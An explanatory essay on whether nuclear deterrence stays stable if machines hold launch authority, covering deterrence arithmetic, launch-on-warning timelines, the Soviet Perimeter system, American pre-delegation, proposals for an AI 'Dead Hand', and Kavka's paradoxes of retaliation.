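# Can deterrence be stable when machines decide whether to launch?

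## Deterrence, stability and the decision to launch

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. States have long done this with armies and fleets, but since 1945 the word has mostly been associated with nuclear weapons. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation hopes that this threat will prevent the attack. People have been responsible for reading the warnings, deciding whether to retaliate and passing on the order, with computers helping them since the 1960s. Advances in artificial intelligence could allow a machine to make the decision itself. Judging whether that would make deterrence more stable or more dangerous requires some terms from Cold War strategy and a little arithmetic.

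### When an attacker holds back

A defender can deter an attack by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the attack likely to fail, for example by placing troops, mines and air defences at the border. Punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, perhaps somewhere else. Schaub (2009) fits both into one comparison, in which the adversary weighs the expected value of complying against the expected value of defying. Denial lowers the benefits of defiance, and punishment increases the harm that follows from it. Some classic theorists thought denial the more persuasive of the two, according to *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018). An attacker can see defences, but it has to guess whether the defender intends to punish. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on that guess, because no state has a defence that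 could stop a large missile attack and so states rely mostly on punishment.

Strategists call the thing guessed at credibility: how likely the target thinks it is that the defender will carry out the threat. Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, treats it as a probability, and states the basic rule that deterrence works when an attack's expected costs exceed its expected benefits. A threshold follows in a few lines. Let G be what the attacker would gain if nobody punished it, L what it would lose on balance if somebody did, and p its own estimate of the chance of punishment. On average the attack is then worth

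(1 − p)G − pL

to the attacker. If staying at home is worth zero, deterrence holds when this sum is negative, which rearranges to

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose an attacker would gain G = 10 if its target did not retaliate and lose L = 990 if it did. The threshold is then 10/1000, so the attacker should not attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1%. If L were 90, the threshold would be 10%, and if L were 10, it would be 50%. Nuclear weapons make L so large that even a rather doubtful threat of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack.

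This calculation makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the attacker's own estimates of all three quantities are accurate. Attackers have been badly wrong, and Mazarr and colleagues give Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a leading case of a government ignoring strong evidence of the risks. The second is that the attacker loses nothing by holding back. Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared losing a client state if they didn't. If the attacker expects to lose an amount C by doing nothing, the threshold becomes (G + C)/(G + L), and with C = 90 in the example above it rises from 1% to 10%. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that desperation seems to drive aggression more often than opportunism does. A threat therefore needs to come with what strategists call assurance, the target's belief that it will not be struck if it complies, because without that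 belief holding back looks nearly as bad as attacking.

The same threat can also be easy to believe in one setting and hard to believe in another. The economist Thomas Schelling began *The Art of Commitment* (1966) by observing that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. He called threats to fight for the homeland "inherently credible"; a government has to work to make its other threats believable. The difference lies in how much a government would lose by keeping its word. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) points out that threats have a built-in implausibility because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. A president who fires at Russia over the loss of Paris invites a reply against New York, which is still standing, whereas one whose own cities are already burning has much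 less left to protect by holding fire.

The attacker would have to be 99% sure that no survivor would retaliate, even though retaliating at that point would bring nothing back. It is hard to imagine a general staff promising its government that. In the ally's case, the attacker can reasonably imagine the distant protector deciding not to retaliate, so p, the probability of retaliation, may fall below the threshold.

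### Surviving the first blow

The calculations so far assume that the defender can still retaliate after being attacked. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, challenged this assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He complained that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's stock of weapons, even though a single obsolete bomber with an outmoded bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A thousand bombers on a few known airfields may therefore deter less than a handful of submarines that the enemy can't find.

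Deterrence also requires that someone can order the surviving weapons to fire. A decapitation attack kills the leaders or cuts the communications needed to order retaliation, so it can leave a state with every submarine intact and nobody able to tell the crews to fire. We can break p into three parts: the chance that enough weapons survive, the chance that someone with authority is then alive and able to reach them, and the chance that this person gives the order. Suppose an attacker puts these at 90%, 90% and 50%. Their product is about 40%, far above the 1% threshold. If the attacker believes a decapitation strike could cut the second figure to 2%, the product falls to 0.9%, and by this calculation deterrence fails even though the defender loses no more weapons than before.

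The numbers are invented, but the worry behind them is old, and it explains the appeal of arrangements that do not need a living leader at the moment of decision. A government can pre-delegate, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions, or it can build machinery to do part of the job, as the Soviet Union did with a system called Perimeter.

### Stability is more than the absence of war

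Strategic stability exists when no nuclear state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The idea emerged in the late 1950s. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces Schelling's version to a 1957 government report, a 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, and a paper by Wohlstetter. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considers first-strike stability its essence. He explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a stable balance does not rule out war, but any war should be one that somebody chose deliberately because a core interest was at stake.

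Peace and stability therefore don't always occur together. Two states might live in peace for thirty years with missiles so vulnerable to attack that a misread radar screen during a crisis could lead one of them to launch. Two others, with well-hidden submarines, might fight a bloody border war without either having a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out the difference in Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He gave each side two options, to strike or to wait, and three outcomes to care about. Call the value of no all-out war N, the value of striking first F, and the value of suffering the other side's first strike S. If a government thinks there is a chance q that the rival will strike, then waiting is worth (1 − q)N + qS, while striking is worth F. Waiting is the better choice only as long as

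q < (N − F) / (N − S).

Ellsberg called the right-hand side the critical risk. If N is 0 and S is −1,000, the critical risk depends on F. When most of the rival's weapons would survive an attack and be used to retaliate, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck. F might then be −900, which makes the critical risk 90%, so a government would prefer to strike first only if it thought an attack was more than 90% likely. If it could instead destroy most of the rival's weapons before they were launched, F might be −100, and the critical risk would fall to 10%. Even a government that wants peace, and expects to suffer for breaking it, would then prefer to strike first if it saw a 15% chance that the rival was about to attack.

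In the G and L calculation, deterrence fails because the attacker doubts that punishment will come. It can also fail because a government fears that waiting means being attacked. Ellsberg warned that when the critical risk is low, an attack could look rational even on highly ambiguous signs of the kind that any warning system occasionally produces.

His remedy was for each side to make its retaliatory force harder to destroy without making it much better at striking first. Submarines and mobile or hardened missiles qualified. His example of a weapon that does the opposite was unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe, which would add little to retaliation because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy them. But they would do great damage in an American first strike, so Moscow would have more to fear from waiting and would be more likely to attack.

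Stability depends little on whether the two sides are equal. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of course notes, roughly measures instability by multiplying the two sides' penalties for waiting. By that measure, the years when only the United States had the bomb were stable, since Washington risked nothing by waiting. The dangerous case is when both sides could do enormous damage by striking first but very little by striking second.

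### From sensor to crew

The decision to launch is a small part of nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, rules, sensors and communications used to order a nuclear launch or prevent one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to it: looking after the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision has been made. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate systems for nuclear command and control. Shanahan, a retired American general, adds that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises and "mere minutes" in others.

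Automation becomes tempting when there is little time to decide whether to launch. Russian land-based missiles, for example, would take roughly thirty minutes to reach the United States. Governments do not publish a timetable for the decision, so the figures here are approximations like those that former officials and analysts give for the American system.

Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors within about a minute of launch, and ground radars detect the warheads several minutes later. Duty officers then have two or three minutes to say whether the warning looks real. If they think it does, an emergency conference brings in the president, who might have six to ten minutes to hear the options and choose one. Staff confirm the president's identity and send out a coded order, which takes perhaps two minutes more. Crews in the missile silos check the codes and can launch a minute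 or two after that, while submarine crews need about fifteen minutes. Finding people and connecting calls quickly uses up the rest of the attacking missiles' thirty-minute flight, and the silo missiles have to be well clear before the first warheads arrive. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could land in ten to fifteen minutes, which leaves the president almost no time to decide.

Launch on warning means firing within this window, after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has landed. The argument for it is that the enemy knows where the fixed missile silos are, so a leader who waits may lose them. Against a real attack, the policy protects the first two parts of p, surviving weapons and a surviving chain of command. But the leader must act on sensor reports before there is physical proof of an attack. Sensors have given false alarms before, and nobody can recall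 a ballistic missile after launch. A state that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike can wait for an explosion before responding, so it needs the policy much less.

AI could either shorten or lengthen the time a leader has to decide. Horowitz describes a fear that conventional war at machine speed will leave governments too little time, and so push them towards launch on warning and pre-delegation. He also describes a hope that software which recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time. On the figures above, detection and assessment together take about four minutes, so even instant and perfect software would give the president only about four minutes more. That could matter a good deal to someone who has six, but the decision would still be hurried.

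### Fixed rules, learned models and the systems of 2026

In nuclear matters, automation and AI differ greatly, though they are easy to confuse. Older automation follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as sounding an alarm if two sensors both report an object on a ballistic path. Nuclear forces have used it for decades. For instance, a person had to start the American emergency message that carries a launch order, but, as Horowitz notes, the system then delivered it automatically to commanders in the field.

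A machine-learning program learns from examples instead of following written rules. Engineers show it a large number of them, and it adjusts itself until it can pick out the patterns that distinguish, say, a missile launch from a forest fire. It usually produces a judgement with a degree of confidence. Such a program can handle messy data that no one could write rules for, but it is harder to check because there is no list of rules for an inspector to read. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train a nuclear early-warning program on simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones. They might not discover whether it had learned to recognise real attacks or only simulated ones until a decision depended on it.

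Whether a system uses fixed rules or a learned model does not determine whether it has launch authority, the power to give an order to fire that crews will obey without further approval. A crude set of fixed rules could be given that authority, while a very advanced learned model in a radar station could have no authority at all.

Public information about 2026 mostly concerns the second arrangement. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. A Pentagon technology office has also announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. None of these systems orders a launch.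 *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that, for the Pentagon as a whole, nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it mentions some work on the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system.

No state has publicly acknowledged letting an AI system order a nuclear launch, and several nuclear governments have pledged to keep the decision human. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. The cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp describe suggests that the claim about command systems is already becoming outdated, at least for supporting tasks. The claim about decision procedures is harder for outsiders to check, because those procedures are among a government's most closely guarded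 secrets.

Shanahan worries more that AI will influence a launch decision indirectly. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces are adopting AI quickly, and their assessments inform leaders in a crisis. Even if the decision to launch were entirely the president's, it could be based on an analysis that a language model had helped write, without anyone in the room knowing.

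## What it means to give a machine launch authority

A president who reads a machine's analysis and then orders a launch still holds launch authority, even if the analysis was poor. It is less clear when a machine would hold it. Responding to an attack involves five tasks: detecting the attack, judging whether the evidence is good enough, deciding to fire, sending the order to the weapons, and keeping the ability to cancel. A machine can do only some of these.

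Computers have long helped detect attacks and transmit orders without holding launch authority, because a person decides in between. Conversely, a computer could hold launch authority even if people did the detecting and judging. For example, officers could study the radar tracks themselves and report an attack to a computer, which would then select a response and send out codes that the crews must obey.

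*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes an automated launch system as one that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. The system counts as automated because nobody has to approve the launch itself, even though a person can switch the system on and may be able to switch it off again.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, came closest to giving a machine launch authority. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even after a decapitation attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described it to the public in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details.

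In a crisis, the Soviet general staff, the country's highest military body, would activate the system by sending a radio bunker near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The staff normally kept these codes to itself so that nobody lower down could launch. Once the bunker had them, it could work alone.

Sensors then monitored for nuclear explosions. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, listed the signs as light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. The system also checked whether it could still reach the general staff. If it had registered explosions and nobody answered, it treated the leaders as dead.

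At that point, in Schwartz and Horowitz's description, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The order went out through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters and would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending the launch order straight to the missiles, which would fire without any help from their crews. Even if an attack wrecked the cables and masts on the ground, it could not easily stop a transmitter in space.

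On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. According to Blair, one was a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the other, which flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the Soviet Union could transmit a launch order by rocket, but much weaker evidence that a machine could decide to send one, because the general staff had started the exercise.

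### How much did the machine decide?

Two people who should have known gave contradictory accounts of whether a fully automatic launch system was ever built. In December 1992 Korobushin told his American interviewer that a system then in place would launch every surviving missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it "was never realized". He said that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, had rejected it. Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

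David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, offers a way to reconcile some of this. He told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the Soviets had considered a version run entirely by computer and rejected it. According to a book author's interview published by Daily Kos (2009), they thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision, so they kept men in the bunker. If that is right, the system had sensors and command rockets, but a few officers had to decide whether to launch.

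Korobushin's remark about the button still doesn't fit. He made it when asked about an American strategy paper, after saying that the strategy would have been futile, so he may have been overstating how well Soviet retaliation would work. Blair's account also leaves very little to the crew, a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest is "totally automated". The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought his description unlikely but by no means impossible.

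Accounts also differ on the dates. Korobushin said the Soviet Union developed a system in 1977 that could order missile launches, whereas a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* says the Soviets deployed Perimeter within two years of a false alarm in 1983. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether they ever fully deployed it. On balance, Surikov's testimony on the trigger deserves more weight than Korobushin's, because Surikov was admitting that his own design had failed to win approval. Perimeter most likely relied on machines to detect an attack, check for contact and transmit the order, while a crew decided whether to launch, or at least was supposed to.

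The system may have made Soviet leaders more patient. As ABC News describes the reasoning, a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait out a doubtful alarm, and so avoid starting a war by mistake over a flock of geese.

### The American answer was to trust officers

The United States dealt with the same fear mainly by pre-delegation. President Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s by approving instructions for using nuclear weapons in air defence (Burr 2001). According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to allow almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Under instructions from 1959, the authority was most likely to be used after a nuclear attack had made immediate communication between the president and defence officials impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval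 for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

Kennedy kept the instructions, and Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) uses a newly declassified record of an October 1968 White House meeting to show that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental. At the meeting, the national security adviser Walt Rostow told Johnson, "This was dangerous." Johnson changed the orders the next day. Commanders could now limit a nuclear response to the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

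Blair thought the American and Soviet arrangements were much alike, because both depended on broken communications and signs of nuclear explosions at home. Furtherance also shows that an order can be rigid even when no computer carries it out. An officer, however, might still have noticed that something was wrong with it. In 1960 General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected on his own initiative that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether pre-delegation survives today. Burr wrote in 2012 that its status was not public.

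The American case also shows the difference between authority and ability. According to Blair, the Russian and American militaries in 1993 both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the presidents had them. A general who can physically launch may still have no right to do so. Giving a machine the ability to launch in effect gives it the authority, because a computer that is connected to the missiles and has the codes will launch whenever its programmed conditions are met, even if the launch is illegal.

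### Three kinds of trigger

Both Perimeter and the 1959 instructions concern retaliation after nuclear explosions. This kind of trigger uses the best evidence, since a nuclear explosion is hard to fake, and the system has no need to hurry once the weapons built to survive an attack have done so. It can still attack the wrong country, because a bomb's flash and pressure wave don't identify who sent it. If a terrorist group destroyed central Moscow while Perimeter was active, the sensors would register an explosion and the general staff might well stop answering.

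A machine that launched on warning would have only sensor reports to go on, and only minutes to find a mistake in them.

A red-line trigger would fire when a rival did something the government had forbidden. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens NATO with a system that will attack automatically if its sensors detect an intervention. They call the original Dead Hand "a fundamentally defensive system" because it could only respond to a nuclear attack, but the system in their example could help Russia keep conquered land.

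Russia would be starting the nuclear war while its own cities were still intact, so people disagree about whether anyone would believe such a threat.

The harder problem for the engineers is that an intervention has no physical signature. Would a Polish ambulance convoy crossing the border count? Would a British drone filming from international airspace, or forty tanks that stop a kilometre short of it? Before switching the system on, someone would have to define a political term using sensor readings, and the other side would have to guess the definition.

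### Fixed triggers and machines that weigh the situation

With a fixed trigger, people make the decision in advance. They might write the rule "if there are nuclear explosions on our soil and the general staff doesn't answer, fire", and the machine only checks whether the condition is true. A system that weighs the situation might combine radar tracks, intelligence reports and the state of its own side's forces to estimate what is happening, then choose among several responses. If there were one explosion near a naval base and the telephone line was dead, the fixed trigger would fire, while the weighing system might attribute the explosion to an accident and hold fire.

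A machine with launch authority might fire in circumstances its designers never imagined, and if it relied on a learned model, nobody could find those circumstances by reading its rules. An enemy might create them on purpose. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point out that an adversary can craft an input that reliably makes a trained program give the wrong answer.

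Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed a system of the weighing kind in August 2019 because warning times were shrinking (*America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no useful warning. Lowther and McGiffin feared that a president would be unable to make a considered decision and get the order out in time, and that Russia or China might believe a surprise attack could succeed.

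They listed three alternatives to an AI system for dealing with the shortage of time to respond to an attack. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, though many Americans would die before it retaliated. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they would be equally short of time and might agree to arms control. Under the AI option, the president would decide beforehand which response suited which attack. The system would then detect an attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved list and direct forces to carry it out.

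In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) saw eerie similarities between Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system and the Soviet one. But Lowther and McGiffin stressed that theirs would go well beyond a dead man's switch by making its own assessment of the incoming threat.

| Arrangement | Detects | Judges | Decides | Transmits | Can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
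| Normal American procedure | Machines and officers | Officers | President | People and machines | President, until launch |
| American pre-delegation | Machines and officers | Officers | Officers | People and machines | Officers, until launch |
| Perimeter with a crew that can refuse | Machine | Machine | Crew | Machine | Crew, by refusing |
| Perimeter with Surikov's trigger | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Leaders, while in contact |
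| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | Machine | Machine | Machine, from a list the president approved | Machine | Not specified |

Lowther and McGiffin were fairly tentative about AI, writing that it was "no panacea" and that its failures were numerous. They also thought it would be difficult to train, because a program can learn the board game Go by playing it over and over, but it can't practice nuclear war that way. They said their main concern was that the country face the problem, not which solution it chose.

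Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied a month later that the problem was mostly an old one. In *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019) he noted that Russia's new hypersonic glider, the Avangard, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it would give a president more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He thought Russia had designed its new weapons to get past missile defences, and that Vladimir Putin had been open about this.

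He also doubted that the machine would work in a real crisis. A Go program always has accurate information about the board, but in a crisis the enemy would have spent months feeding false information to American sensors and would then start destroying them. Cheaper remedies included mobile command posts, or restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that it could stay airborne longer. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, with instructions for the captain if the government no longer exists.

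O'Brien's point about gliders does not address the threat of a fast cruise missile fired from close to the coast, and six minutes is very little time. But the proposal has trouble with those weapons. Lowther and McGiffin chose their examples partly because radar has difficulty detecting them, and if the sensors miss a missile, faster software won't help a system that fires when it detects an attack. A trigger that waited for explosions would avoid this problem, and so would a larger force of hidden submarines.

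### Four hard cases

Suppose an officer must approve every launch the machine recommends, and always does. Formally, a human is in the loop. Let f be the chance that the machine reports an attack that isn't happening, and a the chance that the officer approves a launch based on that report. The chance of a mistaken launch is then f × a. If the officer rejects nine in ten false reports, a is 0.1 and the risk is a tenth of what it would be without the officer. If the officer always approves, a is 1 and the officer doesn't reduce the risk at all.

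This calculation is the same whether the officer approves because of orders, training or automation bias. In each case the officer only relays the machine's decision, so the machine in effect holds the launch authority. To hold it themselves, officers would need some evidence other than the machine's assessment, and permission to refuse. The dispute over Perimeter is partly about whether the bunker crew had either. Drills would not settle this, because crews are supposed to obey during drills.

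A system that leaders switch on only in a crisis has launch authority once it is on, because by switching it on they accept whatever launch follows. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set off the Soviet system, Korobushin replied that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only during a crisis. Keeping a system off until then reduces the risk of an accidental launch. If a system had one chance in 10,000 of firing by mistake on any given day, leaving it on all year would carry a risk of about 3.6%, and using it for ten days would carry a risk of 0.1%.

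That comparison is too generous, since bombs and broken communications are much more common in a crisis than in an ordinary week. A crisis can also last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a party official who joined Korobushin's interview, said his department regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, "a pre-wartime period", and kept someone on duty every night. By that standard, a system meant only for emergencies could have been running for years.

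A machine has launch authority if its order takes effect unless leaders cancel it, even if they have ten minutes to do so. This veto can look like human control, but silence counts as consent, so the launch goes ahead even if the leaders are dead, asleep or disconnected. If the launch needed their approval instead, it would not happen unless they answered.

According to Korobushin's figures, Soviet radar would confirm an attack about fourteen minutes before the first impact, the order would take thirteen seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles would need a minute to get ready. A ten-minute window that opened at confirmation would have left a little under three minutes to spare. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, the window could easily have been longer than the warning time.

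A system that waited for explosions could allow leaders hours to cancel the launch order, but they would need a working communication line to do so. Losing that line is one of the signs that would lead a system like Perimeter to fire. A single severed cable could therefore suggest that the leaders were dead and also prevent them from correcting the error.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, has no crew. O'Brien describes it as a fast, deep-diving weapon with intercontinental range and a very large warhead, intended for targets such as coastal cities and ports. He also notes that it could hardly reach the air force headquarters in Nebraska. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

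A weapon can be uncrewed without having launch authority. If an officer on a submarine receives an order and sends a Poseidon torpedo towards a port, a person has decided to launch, and the torpedo only has to navigate to its target, as a ballistic missile does. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres. The war might end in that time, but an order to turn back might never arrive because seawater blocks most radio signals.

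A torpedo would have launch authority if a navy left it waiting at sea with instructions to attack when a daily signal stopped. It would keep that authority for as long as it lay there, and it could not distinguish a destroyed government from a broken transmitter.

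## Whether deterrence needs human fear, anger and restraint

Neither a torpedo waiting on the seabed nor a computer that could order a launch feels fear. Some people argue that because deterrence works through the fear of loss, machines can't deter or be deterred, and so have no place in it.

That reasoning confuses making a threat with responding to one. Nuclear rivals do both at once, but the two roles have different requirements.

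The side that threatens doesn't need to feel fear. People keep out of minefields even though mines have no feelings. A retaliating machine could deter human leaders in the same way, as long as they knew about it and expected it to fire.

Deterring a machine is harder, but fear may not be necessary there either. Anything that can count can weigh the gains, losses and probabilities of an attack, but whether a threat deters a machine depends on which losses it counts. A war-planning program might score only the territory its side holds after thirty days. If an attack would gain it 10 points, it would still gain 10 points when the enemy threatened to burn the attacker's cities, so no threat against cities would stop it. If the programmers subtracted 1,000 points for losing the cities, an attack that drew retaliation would score minus 990. The program would then hold back if it put the chance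 of retaliation above 1%, as would a human attacker with the same stakes.

A fixed trigger like the one designed for Perimeter follows preset rules, so threats can't change what it does. An opponent would have to deter the people who might switch it on.

Fear adds caution that the calculation leaves out. If the program estimated the chance of retaliation at 0.9%, it would attack. A head of government told of a 0.9% chance of losing every large city probably would not. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott review research on emotion and report that fearful people judge risks more pessimistically and avoid them more. Anger, by contrast, makes people take more risks and expect to win. A frightened government is therefore easier to deter than a calculating machine, and an angry one may be harder. Programmers could build in some of fear's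 caution by making the program overestimate the chance of retaliation, but they would have to decide by how much.

### Why retaliate at all?

Suppose an attack has destroyed most of a country's large cities, but its leader is alive and its submarines are untouched. The threat of retaliation has failed to prevent this. Firing now would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and might bring more missiles down on the survivors. A leader who cared only about those survivors would have little reason to fire. If an attacker foresees this, the threat may not deter it.

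In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, the philosopher Frederick Kroon describes how strategists in the 1950s faced the retaliation problem. They accepted that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, yet still wanted to base their security on threatening one.

A leader might have practical reasons to retaliate. The enemy may have missiles left that a counterstrike could destroy, or may plan to rule what remains of the world. After a small attack, a leader might also retaliate to protect surviving cities from another. These reasons are weakest after an all-out attack, the case that matters most.

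The economist Robert Frank described an everyday version of the problem in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A man owns a $200 briefcase, and going to court to recover it from a thief would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that the owner is coldly self-interested can take the briefcase safely, but will look for another one if he knows the owner would be furious enough to go to court anyway. The hot-tempered owner is better off, as long as people know about his temper and he rarely has to act on it.

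Frank argues that emotions work as commitments. They make people act against their immediate interest, and others who expect this behave differently. This only works if the emotion is visible and hard to fake, since otherwise people who act purely on calculation would fake it. The psychologist Michael McCullough argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that the purpose of revenge is deterrence.

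McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, apply the idea to nuclear war. They ask why people regard a second strike as so certain when it may bring no social or material gain, and answer that humans share a thirst for retaliation. Liberman (2013), in *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, offers some evidence that people want to punish foreign states for the sake of punishment itself. He found that undergraduates who believed in retribution were more willing to punish states that had behaved badly, even after he allowed for their ideology, their concern for security and their views on whether force works. However, students' answers to a questionnaire may not predict how a president would decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

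Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter, though. Pauly and McDermott argue that a rational leader would never choose mutual destruction, but a person acting on emotion might, and no rival can rule that out.

Diplomats have used this doubt deliberately. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had "become so angry" that they wanted to send troops. In 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would "demand vengeance" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American forces. Pauly and McDermott don't claim that either remark worked, and the effect of each seems hard to separate from that of the armies involved.

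Richard Nixon's attempt to fake the emotion went badly. He wanted North Vietnam to think he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything, and in 1969 he sent eighteen bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. A North Vietnamese official later said this failed to frighten his government because American troops were leaving Vietnam, so Nixon had less force behind his threats. The Soviet ambassador concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. Pauly and McDermott add that Nixon's drinking probably left him with less control over himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed. Seeming mad can also weaken a threat, because an opponent who expects that it might be attacked whatever it does has little reason to give in.

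Duty can also solve the retaliation problem without anger. A submarine captain might obey an order to fire while privately thinking it pointless. The captain would then be carrying out someone else's earlier decision, much as a machine would. So human retaliation may already be more mechanical than talk of vengeance suggests, although a captain can still refuse.

Anger can also weaken deterrence, because the same anger that makes a country's threats believable can make it ignore the other side's threats. Two American presidents in a row had tried to avoid war with Spain before the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. Congress was so angry that it chose war anyway.

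### Kavka's paradoxes

Emotion may explain why a leader would retaliate, but it doesn't make retaliation right. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

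Three odd conclusions follow from Kavka's assumption that when enormous harm is at stake, people should minimize expected harm, provided the risk of doing something inherently evil is small.

The first is that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to. Someone who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, is about as bad as a murderer. But the intention to retaliate itself changes what the enemy does, and if it deters an attack, nobody ever carries it out.

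The second is that a rational and good person can't form this intention. To intend something sincerely, you have to be ready to act on your reasons when the time comes, and this leader already knows that all the reasons will be against doing it. Making a promise to yourself won't help. Kavka calls such a leader "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful person could form the intention easily.

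Third, it follows that a good leader might be morally right to try to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education, to be able to form the intention, and that an already vengeful government might be wrong to reform itself.

Kavka accepts that bluffing will usually be a promising alternative to really intending to retaliate, so few real situations may meet his conditions exactly. Anthony Kenny thought that intending to kill innocent people was wrong even if it prevented a war. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka against Gauthier in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes that there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but that Kenny's sort of argument isn't one of them.

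Kavka mentions machines only in passing, as a way for a defender to delegate the punishment. They seem to remove two of his paradoxes, because a leader who switches on an automatic system doesn't have to intend to retaliate personally and doesn't have to become cruel. But the first paradox comes back in another form, because it might be right to switch on a machine that would then do something terribly wrong. The leader would also have removed the person best placed to stop it.

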